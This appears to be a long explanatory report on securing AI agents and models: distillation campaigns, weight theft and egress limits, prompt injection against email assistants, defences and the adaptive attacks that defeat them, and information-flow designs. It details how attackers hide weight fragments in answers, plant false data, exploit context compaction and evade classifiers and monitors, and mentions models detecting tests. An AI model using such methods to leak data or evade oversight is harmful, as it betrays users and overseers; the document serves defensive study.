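In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers regard it as a legitimate technique, though the companies that sell access to the leading models generally forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Distillation copies some of the teacher's valuable abilities even though the teacher's weights stay in the enclave. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), what the student gains depends partly on how many answers its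 developer can collect and how much computing power is available for training. The student does not necessarily inherit the teacher's safety measures.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies write that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The requests went through the routes any customer uses, including the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of proxies that hid the requests' origin. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

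China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies, and that none of those companies was known to have rebutted them. Evidence from the Chinese side suggests that the practice is real. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

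It is less clear how much the student models gain. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and write that it makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios had argued that abilities acquired this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Whatever the gain, an enclave does not prevent distillation, because the distiller is a customer receiving the answers it paid for.

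An enclave may make distillation harder to catch. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious prompts and accounts, and to subtly degrade the answers that suspected distillers receive. A service that hides prompts from its operator also hides a distiller's prompts. The operator could still notice an account whose usage is out of proportion to its subscription, but only software inside the enclave could examine its prompts.

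Models' answers have also revealed some of their actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary access to OpenAI's interface to recover one layer from each of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer converts the model's internal state into scores for possible next tokens. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and cannot run alone, so the result matters mainly as proof that a public interface can leak exact weights.

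### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are large, so an egress rate limit, which caps how much data can leave the servers per second, slows down a thief who wants all of them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, sending them takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives the defender a chance to notice.

The same limit affects other kinds of theft very differently. The illustrative figures below all assume one megabyte per second and four bytes per token of text.

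| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| Weights, compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 17 hours |
| Weights, compressed 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 2.8 hours |
| Two billion tokens of answers, for distillation | 8 gigabytes | 2.2 hours |
| The text of a bank's letter | 10 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model's weights much further than a company serving the model can, because the company needs the model to stay fast and accurate, while the thief can repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 16 with little loss of accuracy. The factor of 100 is extrapolated from how well larger models' weights compress, so it is less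 certain.

They also estimate the thief's chance of success as (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the theft's length in days. If *p* is 10%, a theft lasting 11.6 days succeeds about 30% of the time. If the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the theft succeeds about 93% of the time. A limit that looks strict for the full file may therefore be far too loose for a compressed one.

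Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and gives no rate. The company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection. This restricts where data can go without capping its speed.

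Servers that answer the public are harder to restrict because their answers need bandwidth. One megabyte per second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the serving software could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers and collect them through customer accounts.

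Their defence has a second, trusted server check those answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known seed, so the second server can work out which token an honest run would have produced. Small rounding differences between machines make the expected token slightly uncertain, and a thief can hide data only within that uncertainty. For a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, the researchers estimate that the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

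The check detects output that differs from what the model would normally write. It does not cover a model whose intended behaviour is to give secrets away, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in the case of weights. It would also miss the email assistant obeying the stranger, because the genuine weights, given that input, produce the tokens that forward the letter, and the second server would compute the same tokens.

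## How reliable are safeguards that train, filter or monitor the model?

The stranger's attack works only if the model produces the tokens that forward the bank's letter. A developer can try to make those tokens less likely, or have another program recognise the attack in time. These model-side safeguards reduce the chance of a leak, but researchers disagree about how much.

### What each safeguard sees

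The most direct method is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt ranks first and the user's request second, while instructions in tool output carry no authority. Training might pair a question with a document containing a planted instruction, and reward the model for answering the question and ignoring the instruction. The software labels each message with its source, so the stranger's email would be marked as tool output, but the label is only one of the influences on which token the model generates next.

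The labels can also be wrong. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. Anything from a stranger's email that remains in the summary then has the same rank as the user's own words.

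Developers who can't retrain a model can change its input instead. Spotlighting labels untrusted passages as coming from outside, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after them. Both techniques make the user's task clearer, but they help less when the hostile text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's.

An input classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads each tool result before the agent does. If it finds passages that look like injected instructions, it blocks the result or removes those passages. An output classifier checks the agent's answers in a similar way. Developers train classifiers on harmless text and known attacks, so a classifier can miss an attack that resembles ordinary correspondence, as Microsoft's did with the EchoLeak email. Classifiers also often lack the context to judge whether a request is routine or hostile.

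A trained model and a classifier added to it can both fail on the same prompt. heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* describes how researchers from the RSAC security conference bypassed both the built-in guardrails of Apple's language models and the filters behind them with up to 76 of 100 random prompts. They typed the prompts themselves to obtain forbidden output, so this was not an attack by a third party. Apple responded by changing its operating systems and Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models.

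A monitor examines what the agent does. In the simplest version, a second model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If a tool call from the first run appears again in the second, the tool results probably caused it, since the user's request was gone. Monitors have trouble with actions that fit the request. For example, if a user tells her assistant to deal with her new mail, that could well include sending a document to someone who wrote to her.

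Monitors can also be too slow. The monitor in *Attestation is All You Need* watches an agent's file access and network connections and compares them with limits derived from its task. These limits alone detected 75% of the attacks in the researchers' own test suite, and adding signatures of known attacks raised this to 100%. The monitor checked once a second and had a median detection time of less than a second. That is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but not to stop a bank letter from being sent. The researchers accept that they cannot prevent every injection and aim to contain the effects.

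### Hostile text that gives no orders

Training and filtering can exploit the fact that an injected instruction addresses the model, which ordinary letters rarely do. An attacker can avoid addressing the model by writing false information instead, such as a new address for the user's accountant, and waiting for the user to ask her assistant to send the accountant her tax records.

Fei and colleagues tested a financial version of this. The user had already said which account she paid her rent to, and a notice written by the attacker gave a different one as plain data rather than as an instruction. An outside program determined which payments to permit based on the user's request. When the program read a leading model's summary of the conversation, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the policy and 59% when another did. It never did so when it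 read the user's own words. The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged injected data.

They also proved a limit on any checker that reads only text and isn't told who wrote which part. Suppose the checker must decide whether to permit an action that uses a record, such as an account number. Let *P*<sub>L</sub> be the probability distribution of everything it reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P*<sub>A</sub> the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub> be its chances of permitting the action in the two cases. Then

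*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The proof relies on the checker's decision depending only on the text, which means its acceptance rate can't differ between the two cases by more than this distance. For example, if the distance is 0.1 and the checker accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones.

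The bound applies to any model, from a small classifier to the most capable one available. How much it matters in practice depends on how well the attacker can imitate genuine messages. A stranger who has never seen the accountant's emails will make mistakes that a good checker could notice. To do better than the bound, a system needs evidence of who wrote the text. Fei and colleagues therefore authenticate the user's messages when they arrive and pass them unchanged to the program that sets the permissions. When the user relies on someone else's document for facts, the system would have to authenticate that document's source.

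### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most published figures on injection defences come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It puts an agent in a simulated environment, such as a bank or a workplace chat service, gives it a user's request and plants hostile text in something the agent will read. The agent's tool calls change the state of the simulation, so the benchmark can check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Two successors from 2026 widen the range of tasks. AgentDyn has more open-ended ones, and DTap has more than fifty environments that imitate products such as Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack.

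AgentDojo, like most such benchmarks, uses a fixed set of hostile texts, so a developer can build a defence that blocks those texts and little else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden answers. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in making defences look weak.

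"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its automated attacks repeatedly tried a text on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in a contest. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported success rates close to zero.

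Every kind of safeguard described above did badly. Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to ignore instructions in data let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked and 95% against one who did. On the subset of scenarios used to compare automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

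These attackers had advantages that the stranger may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the classifiers, their software had access to each classifier's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it took. But the stranger can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it in private, because every customer gets the same model.

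Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less to work with. Their benchmark generates new attacks on the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A language model writes six attempts for each target, guided only by whether earlier attempts worked. They tested ten defences on five models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text.

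In this test, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and about 72% of those that had six rounds to improve. It stopped only 29% of those from Nasr and colleagues' well-equipped attacker. The two studies used different agents, so the last two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a filter's measured reliability clearly depends heavily on the tester's effort.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter added to it would have scored well. Filters can also remove harmless text that agents need, which is why PIGuard and another classifier, ProtectAI, reduced the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

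The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. Some stated the action and every detail, some left details such as a payment amount to a document, and some left the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully stated tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. A request to deal with new mail belongs in the last group. When the user leaves the choice of action to the assistant, hostile text can pass as part of the task without looking like an instruction.

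Defences that restrict the agent's actions through rules enforced outside the model did not show this pattern, though some also blocked useful work.

### How recent models perform

The agents in these studies ran on small or older models. Some developers have since made their newest models much harder to manipulate through prompt injection, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Some of those figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that attacks models on developers' behalf.

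The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from its system card, the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. VentureBeat later reported system card figures for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder did so for Opus 5, released in July.

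| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03%, or 2.09% with added safeguards | |
| Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan benchmark | | 5.5% after 15 |
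| Opus 5 | Later Gray Swan benchmark | | 2.0% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Browsing the web | | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The single-attempt column better reflects the risk from an opportunist who sends one email and moves on, while the other column is closer to the risk from someone who keeps attacking a chosen victim. Opus 4.6 resisted more than four out of five single attacks while operating a screen, but an attacker with 200 attempts usually got through, even with Anthropic's added safeguards.

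Rows from different tests are hard to compare. The coding figure got worse between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, perhaps only because the second test used a stronger attacker. The clearest evidence of progress comes from the later Gray Swan benchmark, which was run on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The attack success rate was less than half as high for Opus 5.

The improvement has continued since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) presents its resistance to injection as the main news. This resistance matters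 because companies often give such work to small models, which have tended to be easier to attack.

Fewer detailed figures exist for other developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes a test against known injection attacks, the sort of evaluation that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. The Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 also covered Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and attackers succeeded against models in that group up to 92% of the time. Both companies have since released newer models, so those results are weak evidence about their current products.

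Tests also differ from real use. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the simulated scenarios in its broader audit of model behaviour don't match the mix of situations in real deployments. It adds that a flaw in a simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested and change how it behaves. Injection tests in simulated mailboxes and websites could have the same problem.

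### From one attempt to many

A low failure rate can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, which a stranger could easily make by email, it is about 95%.

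Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show. With a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 1%, but it is still 1% after 100 attempts because repeating an attack never changes the result. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios and attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula overestimates the overall success rate for repeated attempts.

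Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt. Six rounds of this raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%. A text that works may also work on other people's assistants, since they run the same weights. Defenders can learn too, by blocking a sender who keeps trying or by retraining the model on attacks they have caught.

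Dependence between attempts doesn't change the expected number of leaks. If a million assistants each read one hostile email and the success rate is 0.01%, 100 mailboxes will leak on average. The leaks might be scattered among users, or one successful text might cause many leaks at once, with none on most other days.

Even a result of zero successful attacks leaves some doubt. Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones it will meet, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Developers choose their test scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

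### Will injection go away?

Official bodies and developers have mostly expected prompt injection to persist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the argument that language models lack the separate slot for data that makes SQL injection preventable. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Willison (2025) quotes an essay in which Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe a way around each proposed remedy. Attackers can write their own delimiters, claim a higher rank in the instruction hierarchy, or attack a second model added as a safeguard along with the first.

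The case for optimism rests on recent measurements. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other test scores. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Schneier titled a 2026 blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

Both sides can be right, because the sceptics are arguing about whether attacks remain possible, while the new figures measure how often they succeed. The sceptics' argument about architecture doesn't imply that the rate must stay high, and the figures don't show that Anthropic has separated instructions from data. Testing the newest models against attackers with the time and resources that Nasr and colleagues had would settle the practical question. Fifteen attempts per scenario is few by comparison,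 and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked almost perfect until then.

### A rate and a promise

An enclave offers a different kind of guarantee for confidentiality. Nasr and colleagues explain that cryptographers define security against every attacker who stays within a stated limit on computing power. Someone who guessed a 128-bit encryption key a trillion times a second for a century would have about one chance in 10<sup>17</sup> of finding it. Extra attempts make no practical difference, and choosing guesses more cleverly doesn't help.

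A measured injection rate reflects only the attackers who took part in the test. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an experiment never proves it robust. The rate also applies only to the model and tools tested. Anthropic's figures for the same model differed greatly between coding and operating a computer through its screen, so a user who adds a tool to an assistant may create a setup that nobody has tested.

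The comparison makes enclaves look slightly better than they are, because Fabricked and the interposer attacks bypassed the encryption and nobody had estimated the probability of those failures beforehand. But customers could identify which guarantee Fabricked had broken and which processors it affected, and they could refuse to use those processors until AMD had repaired them. If the stranger's email succeeds against an assistant with a published failure rate of 2%, the developer has broken no guarantee, and the user can't know in advance which email will succeed.

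Such a figure is still useful for choosing between two assistants, or for deciding whether to let one read the bank's letters. A company with a thousand low-value mailboxes might reasonably accept a small risk of losing one. A low average rate is less reassuring to a patient whose mailbox contains test results, because a single leak can't be undone.

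## Which designs limit what a manipulated model can leak?

Ordinary code outside the model enforces an action limit, so the limit works the same way however the model responds to the stranger's email. Its designers assume that the model may already be doing whatever the email asks. If the code blocks mail to anyone outside the user's contacts, a more persuasive email makes no difference, because the code only compares addresses.

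The same rule stops the assistant from answering a new customer. Much of the research on action limits is about blocking the theft while losing as little of this useful work as possible.

### Ryoan: a sandbox inside an enclave

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) combined enclaves with limits on the program inside them, years before today's language-model agents. In one example, a customer gives genetic data to the testing company 23andMe, which passes part of the analysis to Amazon's machine-learning service. Haven and similar systems protect a program the user trusts from a host the user doesn't. This customer has no reason to trust the program or the host, since the company that wrote the program may also run the server and could use both to steal her data.

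An enclave alone would not stop them, because the program could signal to the host through its ordinary requests to the operating system, for instance by reading a file in pieces whose number and sizes encode the secret. Ryoan therefore puts a sandbox inside the enclave and runs the untrusted program inside the sandbox. The customer uses attestation to check the sandbox, so she doesn't have to inspect the program.

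The sandbox takes the program through a fixed cycle:

1. The program starts and loads what it needs, such as a virus database. It can use files and the network because it has not yet seen the customer's data.
2. The sandbox hands over one complete request, such as one email. From then on the program cannot call the operating system, and any files it creates exist only in the enclave's memory.
3. The program writes its answer to a buffer. The sandbox pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the length of the input, so the size reveals nothing about the content.
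4. The sandbox passes the answer to the next program on a route the customer has approved, or back to her. It then erases every change the program made since receiving the request.

The program can still leak data by varying when it finishes. If the sandbox rounds the finishing time to one of eight values, each request can leak log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. The reset keeps this leak small. Hunt and colleagues warn that an email filter allowed to handle several messages between resets could store a password from one of them and leak it gradually. A fixed running time would close the channel, but they left that for later work. They also did not try to close hardware channels such as the processor's cache.

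Processing one request at a time is slow. The virus scanner took 24 seconds to load and about 0.12 seconds to scan an email, so restarting it for each message would have been impractical. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the loaded program and restores the parts that changed. The four test applications still ran 27% to 419% slower than on ordinary Linux. Those figures are partly simulated, because processors with all the features Ryoan needed were not yet available.

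The larger drawback is that the program can do less. Like the sealed assistant described earlier, a model confined this way could summarise mail but not reply to it, and could still mislead the user. It would also keep no information from one request to the next.

### Taking tools away

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent's task changes with every request, so a fixed list of permissions is either too broad or too narrow. Progent, a system that Fei and colleagues tested, has a model write the list from the user's request before any tool runs. The list names the permitted tools and limits their arguments, and a separate program enforces it. If the user asks what she spent in March, the list contains no payment tool, so hostile text in a transaction record can't trigger a payment.

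Agents completed 12% of later tasks when Progent kept the list of permitted actions from the first request, and 68% when it wrote a new list for each request. But each new list gives the attacker another chance to get an action permitted. In one example, Progent blocked a transfer requested in a hostile transaction record. The software then replaced the conversation with a summary that described the transfer as unfinished work, and Progent's next list permitted exactly one payment, to the attacker. When Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked sessions with the list based only on the user's authenticated messages, none of the attacker's actions went through.

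A developer can also remove one of the three conditions for data theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by limiting ChatGPT's outbound requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* studies a more selective version called a fence. Ordinary code, called a monitor, allows or denies each tool call, and it blocks the dangerous tools once the agent reads untrusted text. For example, an agent might look up the user's account number and then summarise a stranger's email. If the agent can fetch web pages, instructions in the email can make it fetch a web address that contains the account number. With the fence, the model can still try to fetch the address, but the monitor denies the request.

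The agent's tools have to be locked before it reads untrusted text, such as an email. If it reads the email and then a secret while the tools are still unlocked, it can send the secret out. Locking the tools after the email but before the secret protects that secret, but the agent could already have sent out anything that was in its context earlier.

A fence on the send tool would also stop the email assistant from replying to any message it had read. Starting a fresh session, with nothing kept from earlier messages, can restore access to the tool, but the monitor removes it again when the assistant reads the next message. The assistant could therefore send mail only at the start of a session, before reading anything written by a stranger.

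### Asking the user

User approval lets an agent keep its tools, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant whose user approves a reply. If her approval covers the next use of the send tool, a manipulated model can use that approval to send her private data first, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. Limiting the approval to the exact recipient and text of her reply prevents this leak.

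Frequent approval requests wear people down. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call this confirmation fatigue, which may explain why so few people refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's test. They therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs, and propose asking the user about the source instead of the action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. She then has to judge the email correctly the first time, because endorsing it also approves any hostile item in the list.

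### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, a model plans the steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, and ordinary code then carries them out. Untrusted text can't add a step, but it may still determine what a planned step does. If the user asks the assistant to write to Bob at the address he gave in a chat, the plan is fixed but the address comes from the chat.

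Willison's dual LLM pattern, from 2023, divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. For the message to Bob, the program reads the chat, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address and sends the message. Hostile text in the chat cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

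CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function checks these records and allows or denies the call. A developer could forbid sending anything to an address taken from untrusted text. That would stop the attack, but it would also block the message when the address was genuine.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information flow control, in which every piece of data carries a label and the system blocks flows that the labels forbid. Kolluri and colleagues trace the method to Dorothy Denning's *A lattice model of secure information flow* (1976). The labels form an ordered set, and any two have a least upper bound, written ⊔. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is

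ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>

For integrity, the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the label of the result is the intersection of their reader sets. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

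Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a language model's input influenced its answer, so the safe course is to give the answer the combined label of everything in the model's context (the text it has been given so far). Once the context includes one untrusted email, every later decision is labeled untrusted too.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed Microsoft's FIDES to delay the point at which the context's label becomes more restrictive. When a tool returns data that would cause this, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Less restricted results stay visible. The model can open a variable if it has to, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

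The model can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for hostile instructions, so a developer may let such answers influence important actions.

Kolluri and colleagues permit an outgoing message if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** the model decided to send it in a trusted context.
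- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive it is already allowed to read its contents.

Suppose the email assistant uses FIDES with a policy that labels all incoming mail untrusted and lists the user and the sender as each message's readers.

1. The user asks the assistant to deal with her new mail. Her request is trusted, so the context is trusted.
2. The mailbox tool returns the stranger's message, readable by the user and the stranger, and the bank's letter, readable by the user and the bank. Both are untrusted.
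3. FIDES stores the two messages in variables. The model sees only their names, and the context remains trusted.
4. The model cannot deal with mail it hasn't read, so it opens both variables. The context becomes untrusted, and its readers are now {user, stranger} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}.
5. The model follows the stranger's instructions and proposes sending the bank's letter to the stranger.
6. The policy code finds that the context is untrusted and that the stranger may not read the letter. Both conditions fail, so it blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

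The code would treat an innocent reply to the user's plumber the same way, because only the user may read text the model wrote in this context. The user would have to approve that reply.

A narrower request avoids this. If she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail and send the summary to her accountant, whose address she supplies, the model can plan every step without opening a variable. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the send tool emails it to the accountant. The system allows this because the decision to send came from a trusted context. The stranger cannot change the recipient or add another message, but could still distort the summary, because the quarantined model read their text.

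### What the benchmarks show

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off. With the same checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple labelled agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Sources differ on how much these designs reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES and CaMeL reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%.

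They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Earlier studies compared a protected agent, which had to finish without human help, with an unprotected one that could take any action. Many real agents ask the user before important actions, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that each design would need. They also built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose model knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. These are their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

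| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With a different model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7% when both could ask for help). The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, so the approval counts measure how often the user must decide but do not measure how well she decides.

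PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a benchmark of browsing tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted a simple agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA stopped all of them without asking for approval, and it completed at least as many tasks as the simple agent. The tasks suited PRUDENTIA because the agent only had to upvote a post or leave a comment, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

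Another successor, CaMeLoT by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before running it. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so a long task may run almost to the end before a rule stops it. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a state machine and uses a model checker, a tool that searches every possible path, to look for violations. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the offending path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent that opens an incident ticket to eventually close it. It treats loops approximately, so it may reject some safe plans.

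### Judging an agent against one that never obeys

A benchmark tests only the attacks it contains. A proof about every attack requires an exact definition of a leak. Strict noninterference is one such definition, but it is too demanding for a useful assistant. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and its companion paper by Dongol instead compare the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted text only as data, never as instructions.

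Let a run be one complete execution of an agent. For a run *τ*, let Act(*τ*) be the attacker's actions, such as the emails the attacker wrote, and Obs(*τ*) what the attacker observes. Two runs that start from different secrets form a leak if

Act(*τ*<sub>1</sub>) = Act(*τ*<sub>2</sub>) and Obs(*τ*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ Obs(*τ*<sub>2</sub>)

The attacker did the same thing both times and saw different results, so the difference must come from the secrets. An agent has **relative security** if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets in this way, the reference agent also leaks the difference between those two secrets, though the attacker may have to send it a different email.

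For example, a user authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A hostile instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine meeting request wouldn't, so the definition permits it. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, relative security fails, because no email makes the reference agent do that.

The definition can allow a manipulated agent to leak more per run than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker guess a secret and answers only yes or no. Each run reveals one bit, but with the right guess, the answer distinguishes any two secrets. The definition would therefore accept a manipulated agent that revealed the whole secret at once.

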